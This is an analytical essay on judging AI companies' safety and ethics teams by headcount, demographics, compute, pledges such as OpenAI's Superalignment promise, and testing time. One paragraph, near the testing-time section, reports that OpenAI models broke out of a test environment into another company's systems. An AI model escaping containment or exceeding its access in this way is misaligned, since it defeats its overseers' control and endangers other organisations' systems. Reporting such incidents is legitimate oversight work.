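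The text of job advertisements can reveal more than their number. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from one posting for a camera software specialist that OpenAI was planning a portable device with a camera. A posting for a safety job might likewise reveal which dangers a company intends to test for, or who the new employee will report to.

Another approach is to measure how much of a company's published research concerns safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then sorted the titles into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

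The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because people in the field generally rank Anthropic highest for commitment to safety. But the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. A reader also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched. Another reader said that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on science, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence about its chatbots.

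Companies also choose what to publish, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 180 other projects every year.

| | Safety projects published | Other projects published | Safety's share of publications | Safety's share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 10% |

The published share halves because the company is publishing more about its other work. Finke thought something like this might explain the decline in Anthropic's share. One commenter argued that nobody can answer the question from public data, since companies rarely publish research that improves their most capable models. That seems right for comparisons between companies. Finke acknowledged this weakness and suggested weighting each publication by its number of authors and using preprints instead of blog posts. Those changes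 would measure published effort better, but they would still leave out unpublished work.

### What happened when X cut its staff

A change in headcount is easier to interpret than a single figure if the same definitions apply on both dates. The X figures nearly meet this condition, because the regulator, eSafety, specified the categories and the dates. But eSafety found that X had failed to comply with its notice, though X later supplied some of the missing information.

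| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X kept most of its moderators but lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, a cut that the total headcount alone would not show. A company that does this can keep removing posts for a while, but it will probably struggle to improve the tools that find them.

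The episode also allows a rough comparison of X before and after its safety team became much smaller. The median time X took to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts, and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The slower response to direct messages mattered more, because X used no automated tools to find hateful conduct there and relied entirely on users' reports. X found a breach of its rules in 0.86 per cent of the reports before the takeover and 0.75 per cent afterwards, which eSafety did not consider a significant difference.

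Other changes could also have contributed to the delay, so it shouldn't all be attributed to the cuts. The reports that X disclosed rose from about 3,100 a day to about 3,800. X had a new owner with different views on moderation, and it let thousands of banned accounts return without extra scrutiny. eSafety cites a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that the weekly number of antisemitic posts in English roughly doubled after the takeover. Fewer staff, new policies and returning users could each have contributed to that increase.

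The figures are strong evidence that the new owner gave trust and safety work a lower priority, but weaker evidence of how much harm the missing staff would have prevented. eSafety wrote only that companies with few trust and safety staff "may have reduced capacity" to respond to online hate, so that the burden tends to fall on the people suffering the abuse.

### What a headcount can rule out

Arithmetic can show that a team is too small to do the work its company says it does. Suppose a company says that its ethics team thoroughly reviews all 250 of its launches each year, and a thorough review takes one person two weeks. Someone who works 46 weeks a year can complete 23 reviews. A team of four can complete 92, so at least 158 launches go ahead without a thorough review. The company would need at least 11 people to review every launch, even if they did nothing else.

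The result depends heavily on the time per review. If good software cut it to three days, four people could cover every launch with time to spare. An outsider using this argument should therefore ask the company how many people do reviews, how long each review takes, and how many launches they cover.

Giving somebody responsibility for a goal also seems to make a difference. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used workforce data from 1971 to 2002 to study diversity programmes at 708 private workplaces in the United States. It examined changes in the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management after employers adopted each kind of programme. Assigning responsibility, for example to dedicated staff or a committee, preceded wider gains than diversity training did. Training and mentoring also had better results at workplaces that had assigned responsibility.

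This is better evidence than most we have on AI companies, because it measures results instead of staff impressions. But it is only indirect evidence about product safety. Employers chose their own programmes, and those that appointed diversity staff may also have been more determined to change in other ways. Managers can also count promotions much more easily than harms that did not happen. The study doesn't show whether 200 people achieve more than 100. It mainly gives a reason to worry about a company where nobody is responsible for safety, and the example of hateful conduct at X shows why it is worth checking whether a count of zero really means that nobody is responsible.

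A low headcount is much weaker evidence that a team has no influence. Three people can't examine hundreds of products, but they can change the most important decision of the year if the company won't release its new model without their agreement. A team of two hundred may review every product without changing any of them if product managers are free to ignore its findings. An outsider can therefore use headcount to reject a claim that a team reviews everything, but not to show that anyone acts on its reviews.

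## What does the make-up of a team show?

Outsiders often count the women or ethnic minority members on an ethics team and conclude that the team represents the people whom the company's products affect, that it notices more kinds of harm than a more uniform team would, or that it has influence. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a team without the others.

### What each claim would need

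To show that a team represents the people its company affects, we need figures on those people as well as on the team. Suppose most users of a chatbot live in India and Brazil, and the team testing it is four women and four men who all grew up in California. The team roughly matches the users in sex but not in language, income or nationality, and which of these traits matters depends on the harm in question. Even a perfect match would show only that the team resembles the users, who did not choose these eight people and cannot replace them, so it also matters whether the team ever consults users.

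One way to test the claim about noticing harm is to compare what different teams find in the same product. For example, two teams of eight could test one chatbot for a week, and a third group could count the real problems each team found. An easier method is to look at which groups a team mentions when it writes about harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) does this for published research. It checks whether the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 mention harm to people, discuss race or name Black communities. Someone with access to a team's reports could do the same count for those written before and after the team's membership changed, though a report can mention a group without finding anything that harms it.

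Measuring a team's influence requires Dahl's comparison of the company with and without the team. Demographic figures don't show what the company does with the team's advice, and neither do members' professional backgrounds. A team without engineers will struggle to test a model itself, and a team without lawyers may not notice that a law applies, but even when a team has the expertise it needs, the company may not act on its work.

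### Women's share of AI jobs

In the most recent large set of figures, which LinkedIn released in August 2026, women made up 26 per cent of US hires into AI jobs in 2025 and 50 per cent of hires into other occupations. The hiring figures come from members' profiles and the pay figures from job advertisements, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The table combines figures from Axios for two common jobs with figures from Fortune (2026) for two senior ones. A "member of technical staff" at an AI company often does both research and engineering, and a data annotator labels the examples that models learn from.

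| Job | Women's share | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Director of AI | 26% | about $300,000 |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $223,000 |
| Data annotator | about 50% | $51,000 |

(Fortune puts the pay of members of technical staff somewhat higher, at about $245,000.)

The best-known figure from the same research is that women hold 13 per cent of top positions at AI companies. LinkedIn refers more narrowly to "C-suite AI leadership roles", so the figure probably leaves out, say, a finance chief with no background in AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the equivalent share outside the AI industry is about 19 per cent, and that the analysis covered roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Cox explains in the newsletter The Persistent that a company counted as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs were explicitly AI-related. A company with 100,000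 employees and 8,000 AI jobs would therefore not count, although it may have more AI staff than most companies that do.

Part of the difference between companies in women's share of jobs comes from the kinds of jobs they offer and the countries they operate in. Cox reports that, after adjusting for such factors, women's share was still about five percentage points lower at AI companies than elsewhere, nearly ten points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and about 15 points lower in the C-suite than in junior positions.

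A company's figures also depend on who is available to hire. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that women had on average made up less than 18 per cent of people completing AI doctorates in North America. If companies recruited their technical staff mainly from this group, we would expect women to make up about 18 per cent of those staff even if every applicant were treated equally. A low share is therefore weak evidence of discrimination without figures on applicants. The comparison doesn't rule out discrimination, though, because the doctoral figure is old and many technical staff have no doctorate.

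### The missing data on ethics and safety teams

None of these figures covers ethics and safety teams separately, and no published data on such teams are good enough to compare companies.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which is the nearest thing to data on the make-up of alignment teams. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also academics and staff of non-profit organisations, and nearly all were recruited through posts on two online forums. Women and men seemed to disagree about basic matters, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. This hints that a team's make-up could affect what it works on, but the ratio implies only 12 or 13 women, which is too few to establish a difference.

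Volunteers can also give a very misleading picture of a field. For *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in AI, partly through groups for women and minorities. Women made up 61 per cent of the 796 people who completed the survey, though they are only about 22 per cent of the field. Abdulsalam and colleagues had expected a skew like this and said so.

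Research on fairness looks quite different from research on alignment. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) searched a large archive of papers for 15 topics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and took the 50 most relevant authors on each. Women made up 34 per cent of the authors on bias, fairness and ethics, but 18 per cent of those on the other 12 topics, such as machine translation. Authors at Asian institutions made up 10 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second.

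Many of these researchers work at universities, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with company figures. A company's responsible AI team and its alignment team may differ so much that an average across both describes neither accurately.

Official statistics do not show the make-up of ethics and safety teams. Vargas-Solar (2025) notes in *Bridging the Divide* that government data lack detail about job titles and pay in computing, and that much of the remaining data comes from proprietary analyses. The main US workforce report, the EEO-1, sorts employees by sex, race and ten broad job categories, none of which is ethics or safety.

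### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether engineers from underrepresented groups build less biased systems, using a sample of about 400 machine-learning engineers. Four-fifths were taking a university course in machine learning, many of whom had already graduated, and the rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

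Every engineer had to write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the sort of biographical details found in a job application. They trained the programs on results from an international survey of adult skills. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. One group received representative data. The other three received data with a realistic flaw, which was that the women were not typical of women in general. Of these three groups, one got no help, another got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last got the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

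The researchers also randomised the incentives. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's registered plan, *Biased Programmers?* (2019), describes two levels of accuracy that students might have to reach to pass, and two levels of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes.

Each program then predicted the scores of the same 20,000 people, whose real results the researchers knew. This produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex, to look for discrimination directly.

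The training data was the main cause of biased predictions. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of representative data arose because engineers who had it put in more effort and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. The news site VentureBeat at first reported that white men were the worst at reducing bias, and then had to correct its headline and article.

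The finding is better supported for women than for some minorities. Women were 29 per cent of the engineers, or nearly 120 people. Only about 20 people, or 5 per cent, were Black or Latino, about five in each of the experiment's groups. With so few, the experiment could easily miss a real difference between them and the other engineers.

Demographics did matter when predictions were averaged. Two men's errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave better results than averaging two men's. This improves accuracy without removing a bias that both engineers share. In an invented example, each engineer's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and also underrate women by 4 points. If r is the correlation between two engineers' random errors, the random error in their average has a standard deviation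 of 10 × √((1 + r) ÷ 2). This falls as r falls, but the average still underrates women by 4 points.

| Pair | Correlation (r) | Random error of the average | Underrating of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | 0.6 | 8.9 points | 4 points |
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 7.1 points | 4 points |

Two engineers' independent mistakes partly cancel out, but a bias they share does not. Like mixed pairs, the reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. The technical paper reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

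For ethics and safety teams, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that a woman or a member of a minority will automatically remove bias from a system. It also gives some reason to want a mixed team, because its members may make different mistakes. However, the engineers were building a system with one known type of bias and earned rewards for accuracy. The experiment did not test whether a varied team would think of harms that nobody had listed, which is what most people mean when they say diverse teams notice more.

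The benefit also came from a calculation that gave each engineer's prediction equal weight, which seldom happens in meetings. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) analysed 60,000 practice interviews for software engineers. Women's code received lower ratings than men's, and automated measures of its quality explained only about half of the gap. If colleagues discount some members' views in this way, a team gains less from its variety than the experiment suggests. Those members may also stay silent, since interviewees on ethics teams thought that marginalised staff took a greater risk by objecting.

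Later research has mostly recorded what people believe. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed people who build and manage AI systems and found wide agreement that diverse teams make those systems more ethical and trustworthy. The respondents may be right, but the survey did not test whether they are. The study by Cowgill and colleagues is still unusual because it measured what different people produced.

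### When a higher share means less power

The share of women in a company can rise without any change in their share of the jobs where decisions are made. Suppose a company hires 100 members of technical staff and 100 data annotators, and the share of women in each group matches the table above. Women then get 18 of the technical jobs and 50 of the annotator jobs, which makes them 34 per cent of recruits. If the company hires another 200 annotators with the same share of women, the overall figure rises to 42 per cent, but women still hold only 18 of the 100 jobs that involve designing models.

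A group's share of an ethics team can rise while its influence in the company falls. Suppose two of the eight executives who approve launches are women, as are four of the eight members of the ethics team. The company then moves one of the two women executives to the ethics team and replaces her with a man. Women's share of the ethics team rises from 50 to 56 per cent, which the company can report as progress, but their share of the group that approves launches falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

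No published figures show how often this happens, but the conditions for it are common. Women are better represented in fairness research than in the rest of language technology, and a company may treat fairness work as less important than building products. Tint points out that such differences don't appear in overall diversity figures. Women made up about 21 per cent of all 750 authors in that study, but their share was almost twice as high in one part of the field as in the other.

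Fortune (2025) reported that women held 15 per cent of board seats at 140 of the best-funded private AI companies in California, and that more than 40 per cent of the boards had no women. The second figure adds little to the first, because if five-person boards were filled at random from a pool of directors that was 15 per cent women, about 44 per cent of the boards would have no women (0.85⁵). Boards rarely approve individual products, so it would be more useful to know who sits on the committees that do.

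### More informative comparisons

Comparing an ethics team with the rest of its company reveals more than the team's figures alone.

| Comparison | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Senior and junior members of the team | Whether its variety is only at the bottom | The junior staff may be recent hires who have not had time to rise |
| Pay for the same job and grade in ethics and product teams | How much the company values the work | Rival employers may bid up the pay of product engineers |
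| Promotion rates in ethics and product teams | Whether joining the ethics team harms a career | A small team has few promotions to count |
| The ethics team and the people who approve launches | Whether the groups on the team also take part in decisions | An approver may simply follow a superior's wishes |

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, shows how a group's make-up can differ by seniority. In a comment on AE Studio's survey, MATS gave figures for its winter 2023–24 programme that put women at 20 per cent of trainees and about 8 per cent of mentors. Women also made up about 18 per cent of applicants that winter and 28 per cent the following summer. The gap at the top will narrow if the newcomers stay and advance, but it will persist if they leave early. Records of promotions and departures over several years would show which is happening.

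Pay comparisons should be between people with the same job and grade. An ethics team of lawyers and social scientists will probably earn less on average than a team of machine-learning engineers, whatever the company's managers think of ethics. An engineer taking a pay cut to move from a product team to the safety team is stronger evidence of the safety team's status. Low pay and slow promotion would suggest that the company gives the work a low status and that good people will avoid it, but they are only indirect evidence about the team's influence.

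### The problem of small teams

Each person in a team of eight makes up 12.5 per cent of it. If one of three women leaves and a man replaces her, women's share falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent. A newspaper could truthfully report that the share had dropped by a third, although only one person had left. In a team of 200, the same replacement would change the share by half a percentage point.

Chance also produces big differences between small teams. Suppose that 30 per cent of suitable candidates are women and that each company picks eight candidates at random.

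| Women in a team of eight | Probability |
|---|---|
| None or one | 26% |
| Two or three | 55% |
| Four or more | 19% |

Among 100 companies that hire in exactly this way, about 26 would have a team with at most one woman, and about 19 would have a team that is at least half female. Ranking these companies by the make-up of their teams would reward some and punish others for luck. Luck also affects promotion rates. If 2 of 20 ethics staff and 36 of 200 product staff are promoted in a year, the rates are 10 and 18 per cent, but two more promotions in the ethics team would raise its rate to 20 per cent.

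Small teams also make it hard to protect privacy. Abdulsalam and colleagues did not report results for groups of fewer than 30 people, or fewer than 10 within a single employer. A team of eight would fall below both limits. If a company published the team's pay by sex and ethnicity, colleagues could work out what particular people earned.

### Why publish the figures anyway?

Companies are publishing less workforce diversity data than they used to. In November 2025, Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft had stopped releasing theirs. Savage and Olson's *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (2026) found that 24 of the 100 largest listed US companies withheld their EEO-1 reports in 2025 after releasing them the year before, while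 60 still published them. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting the reports.

The best argument for publishing figures on a team's make-up is that unfair hiring and promotion are wrong, whether or not the team has influence, and are hard to detect one case at a time. The culture consultant Abi Adamson told HR Brew (2025) that companies which drop their diversity reports are "also ending transparency around discrimination". National figures that cover many years and separate levels of seniority can show patterns that a single figure for the whole workforce would hide. Savage and Olson report that women's share of senior management at the companies covered rose from 29.2 to 34.5 per cent in the decade to 2023, but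 Black and Hispanic women remained sharply underrepresented.

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, objects that collecting the figures costs employers hundreds of millions of dollars and may encourage them to discriminate to improve their numbers. A group of former officials replied that there is little evidence of this, and lawyers expect most companies to keep the data anyway in case somebody sues them. But Lucas's concern about incentives deserves some weight in a small team, where a single hire can change the share by 12.5 points. A manager with a target to meet would be under pressure to choose that person by sex or race.

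A company can reduce this risk by publishing counts without setting targets for individual teams. To protect privacy, it could combine the figures for several small teams and report how many people joined, left and were promoted over five years instead of yearly percentages. The figures would be far more useful if they also covered the people who approve launches. Where a company names those people, outsiders can already compare them with the ethics team.

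## How much money, computing power and time does the team control?

A staff list doesn't show what a team has to work with. To test whether a training method makes a large AI model more honest, a researcher has to train the model with and without it, which can occupy many specialised chips for days or weeks. Someone studying whether a social network harms teenagers needs data on how teenagers use it. A tester needs the finished model before customers get it. Without such resources, even a large team can do little except write memos.

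Resources are also a better sign of influence than headcount, because other teams in the company want the same chips, engineers and time. If leaders give a safety team chips that they would otherwise have given to a product team, the safety team has changed one of their decisions. A request for resources is therefore a small version of Dahl's test, although a team whose request is granted has so far changed only the budget, not a product.

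### Four measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Requests granted | What the team received as a share of what it asked for |
| Computing power used | The team's use as a share of the company's total over the same period |
| Testing time | Days between the team receiving the final version of a model and the launch |
| Engineers for fixes | Engineers whom the team can assign to repair a problem without a product manager's consent |

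Evaluators should weight requests by amount when they calculate the share granted. Suppose a team asks for 1,000 chips in ten requests, and managers grant nine requests for 10 chips each but refuse one for 910. The team gets only 9 per cent of the chips it asked for, although managers granted 90 per cent of its requests. Evaluators should also count unanswered requests. If managers grant three requests, refuse two and ignore five, they have granted 60 per cent of the requests they answered but only 30 per cent of all requests. A team can also reach a success rate of 100 per cent by asking only for what it expects to get, even as it does less and less work.

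The main mistake in measuring a safety team's share of computing power is comparing it with the wrong total. If a company has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 do research, a safety team using 2,000 has 2 per cent of all the chips or 5 per cent of the research chips. The second figure is the better guide to priorities, because the chips that serve customers were never available for research. The computing power the team used is also a better measure than the amount it was promised.

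The number of engineers on the team matters because, as ethics staff told interviewers, finding a problem is usually easier than getting it fixed. Suppose a team finds 60 problems a year and each takes one engineer four weeks to repair. Two engineers who each work 46 weeks a year can repair 23 of them, and the team has to persuade product managers to deal with the other 37.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

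On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

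OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), states the promise twice. The opening paragraph introduces the new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power). A longer version further down promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence. In that passage, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

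People have interpreted the 20 per cent in very different ways. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and that this tripled every year. The table gives the share of the company's current computing power that each interpretation would require.

| Meaning of "20%" | At the pledge | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
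| 20% of the July 2023 amount, in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

After one year the company has 300 units. A fifth of its current capacity is 60 units, while a fifth of its original capacity is 20 units, or 5 units a year when spread over four years. Tripling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year, though capacity may not grow at exactly the same rate.

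The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous interpretation, which is probably the one most people remember. The other two are both possible. The short version of the promise mentions four years only as the deadline for solving the problem, which better fits a fifth of the original capacity every year. But "over the next four years" could equally describe the period in which OpenAI would use a fixed total. The wording doesn't require even amounts, so the company could provide almost nothing for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If the promise meant a fixed total, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken it.

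### What the Superalignment team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or a small share at first and a large one later. All of them said the team never got close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

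OpenAI allocated its computing power every quarter. Between allocations, researchers could apply for extra "flex" compute for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published an experiment in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

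Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, shortly before OpenAI disbanded the team. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If those five are right, the team's resources depended on one person's relationship with the chief executive, and a written allocation might have protected them. If the shortage came first, leaders had never given the team the priority that the announcement implied. Both could be partly true. In either case, a count of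 the team's 25 or so members would not have revealed the shortage.

According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later 18-month investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker found that the team had received only 1–2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the resulting article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

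Whether this broke the promise of 20 per cent depends on which total the figure is a share of. Spread evenly over four years, the promise would require 5 per cent a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, or about 1.7 per cent of the total after it tripled in a year. If the figure is a share of everything OpenAI had by the spring of 2024, the team got close to what this modest interpretation requires. If it is a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, the team got less than half of that.

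OpenAI gave its fullest answer in July 2024, before the New Yorker article. Five US senators had asked whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports the reply from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon said that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, which he described as covering safety research over multiple years, and that the company had always meant it for safety efforts across OpenAI, not for one team. He gave no figure for the computing power used so far.

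The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute, so work on superintelligence elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20 per cent. But the announcement doesn't support extending the promise to safety work in general. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts, the company could have met much of its promise without doing anything new.

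So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise. The evidence that the team was short of computing power is much stronger, because it comes from one of the team's leaders and from several anonymous sources, who risked their jobs or their shares in the company by talking. It would be stronger still with figures for other teams, because chips were in demand throughout OpenAI. If managers were also refusing most of the product teams' extra requests, the refusals would be weaker evidence that safety research had low standing. A promise that outsiders could check would give an amount in chip-hours for each quarter, name the kinds of work that count, and commit the company to publishing what it used.

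### Meta's request for 45 people

Meta's emails about its staff for user well-being are better evidence than anonymous recollections, because executives wrote them at the time and did not expect the public to read them. According to filings in a lawsuit by the state of Tennessee, Nick Clegg, the vice-president for global affairs, wrote to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in August 2021 that the company's efforts to protect young users were "understaffed and fragmented", and asked for 45 more employees, 20 of them engineers (West Hawaii Today, 2024). The new employees were to work on child safety, including bullying, harassment and self-harm (Claims Journal, *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff*, 2024).

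Clegg had heard nothing from Zuckerberg by November, so he sent a smaller proposal. According to court documents described by Silicon Republic, Susan Li, a finance executive who later became chief financial officer, then answered that staffing was too "constrained". Claims Journal, which used emails released by Congress, reports that Zuckerberg rejected the request, but according to the court documents he ignored it for months. The team would have been no better off either way, but a company that records only formal refusals would not count a request that was ignored.

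The smaller proposal also shows why the share of requests granted can mislead. If Meta had approved it, counting only the latest request would have given a success rate of 100 per cent. A fair calculation would compare the number of people Meta supplied with the 45 Clegg originally requested.

Clegg was refused the staff even though he was a senior executive with a strong commercial argument. He warned Zuckerberg that regulators were increasingly concerned and that state attorneys general might sue. Ethics staff elsewhere found legal risk the most effective argument with product teams, but it didn't work here. Clegg's warning later became an exhibit in a state's case against the company.

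Meta has disputed a related accusation, that it defunded work to support people's well-being. A spokesperson told Carrier Management that the company had increased funding, and that hundreds of employees across Meta were building features for this purpose and had produced more than 30 tools for teenagers and families.

This is compatible with the emails, because Meta may have spent more on well-being every year and still refused to spend as much as Clegg thought necessary. If 300 people already did such work, his request would have added 15 per cent. Having hundreds of people spread across the company also doesn't answer the complaint that the work was fragmented, since nobody may have been able to direct them all to the same problem. The emails show that senior people identified a shortage and that the company didn't fill it when they asked, but not what the 45 extra people would have achieved.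 The number of engineers Meta hired for other purposes in the same months would help show whether staffing was really constrained.

### Days to test a model

Teams lose time to a launch date more easily than they lose money or computing power. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for testing its models' safety. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), staff and outside groups had recently received just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days allowed for the o3 model with the six months allowed for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer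 tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping people make biological weapons.

All three articles repeat the same newspaper report, so they amount to one piece of evidence. But the report had eight sources, a respectable number, and they described testing that was less thorough as well as shorter. Less thorough testing is the more serious complaint. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took people a week, and a company that releases a slightly improved model every two months may not need six months to test each one. A short testing period is worrying if the important tests don't fit into it. For example, an experiment in which beginners attempt a difficult laboratory task with a model's help may take weeks, and adding testers won't make the beginners work faster.

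What a team can do with its time also depends on how long repairs take. A full set of tests might take 10 days, and repairing a serious fault and testing again another 15.

| Days before launch | What the team can do without a delay |
|---|---|
| 5 | Run about half of the tests |
| 12 | Finish the tests, but not repair a serious fault |
| 30 | Finish the tests, repair a fault and test again |

A team with 12 days for testing can find a serious fault, but it then has to persuade somebody to postpone the launch. With 30 days and enough engineers, it can have the fault repaired on schedule. More time therefore means the team has to argue for fewer delays. A company with generous testing periods may have few delayed launches as a result, which an outsider could mistake for a sign of a weak team.

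The reported length of testing depends on which version of the model the company counts from, because companies often give testers an early version and then continue training. If testers get an early version 60 days before launch and the final one 5 days before, the company can truthfully say that testing lasted two months, but the team has only 5 days to find out whether the final version behaves differently. Both figures are worth asking for, along with the number of testers, since 40 people working for 5 days do more testing than one person working for 60.

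Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI said in August it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people attack them in search of weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It took these steps because its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and because an unreleased model called Astra had shown very strong hacking skills. The pause shows that OpenAI will give up training time for safety when the danger is plain, though these two events may have persuaded its leaders without any help from a safety team.

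In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Better access doesn't guarantee more time, but outside assessors who are free to publish could report the day they received each model, and readers could compare it with the launch date.

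### Research that nobody uses

All four measures describe what goes into a team's work, but a company can pay for excellent safety research and use none of it. Suppose one company gives its safety team a tenth of its computing power, and the team invents 20 safety methods that product teams never adopt. Another company's team gets half a per cent and produces one test that every model has to pass before release. The second team has more influence on what its company sells, even though it has fewer resources.

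Research that a company doesn't use can still be valuable. Other companies may adopt it, and a method for controlling very capable models may have no use until such models exist. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share the Superalignment team's results widely and saw the safety of other companies' models as part of its work. But a team can influence the rest of the field without influencing its own employer. To distinguish the two, an outsider could ask for a list of the team's finished projects, showing which of the company's products use each one and when they started using it.

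Publications are no substitute for such a list. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies research by its title, which doesn't show how much computing power an experiment used or whether any product changed as a result.

Percentages can also hide how much a team can do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so 1 per cent of that is nearly $100 million. If a safety team's share halved while the company's total quadrupled, the team would have twice as much computing power as before. Whether that is enough depends on whether the team's work takes more computing power as models get bigger. Testing them usually does, but reading a sample of their answers does not.

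Companies would spend some money on safety even without a safety team. A company that sells a chatbot to banks will pay for filters that stop the chatbot from insulting customers, because the banks would otherwise cancel their contracts. If the company counts the filters as safety spending, the total goes up, even though the safety team may have had no part in the decision.

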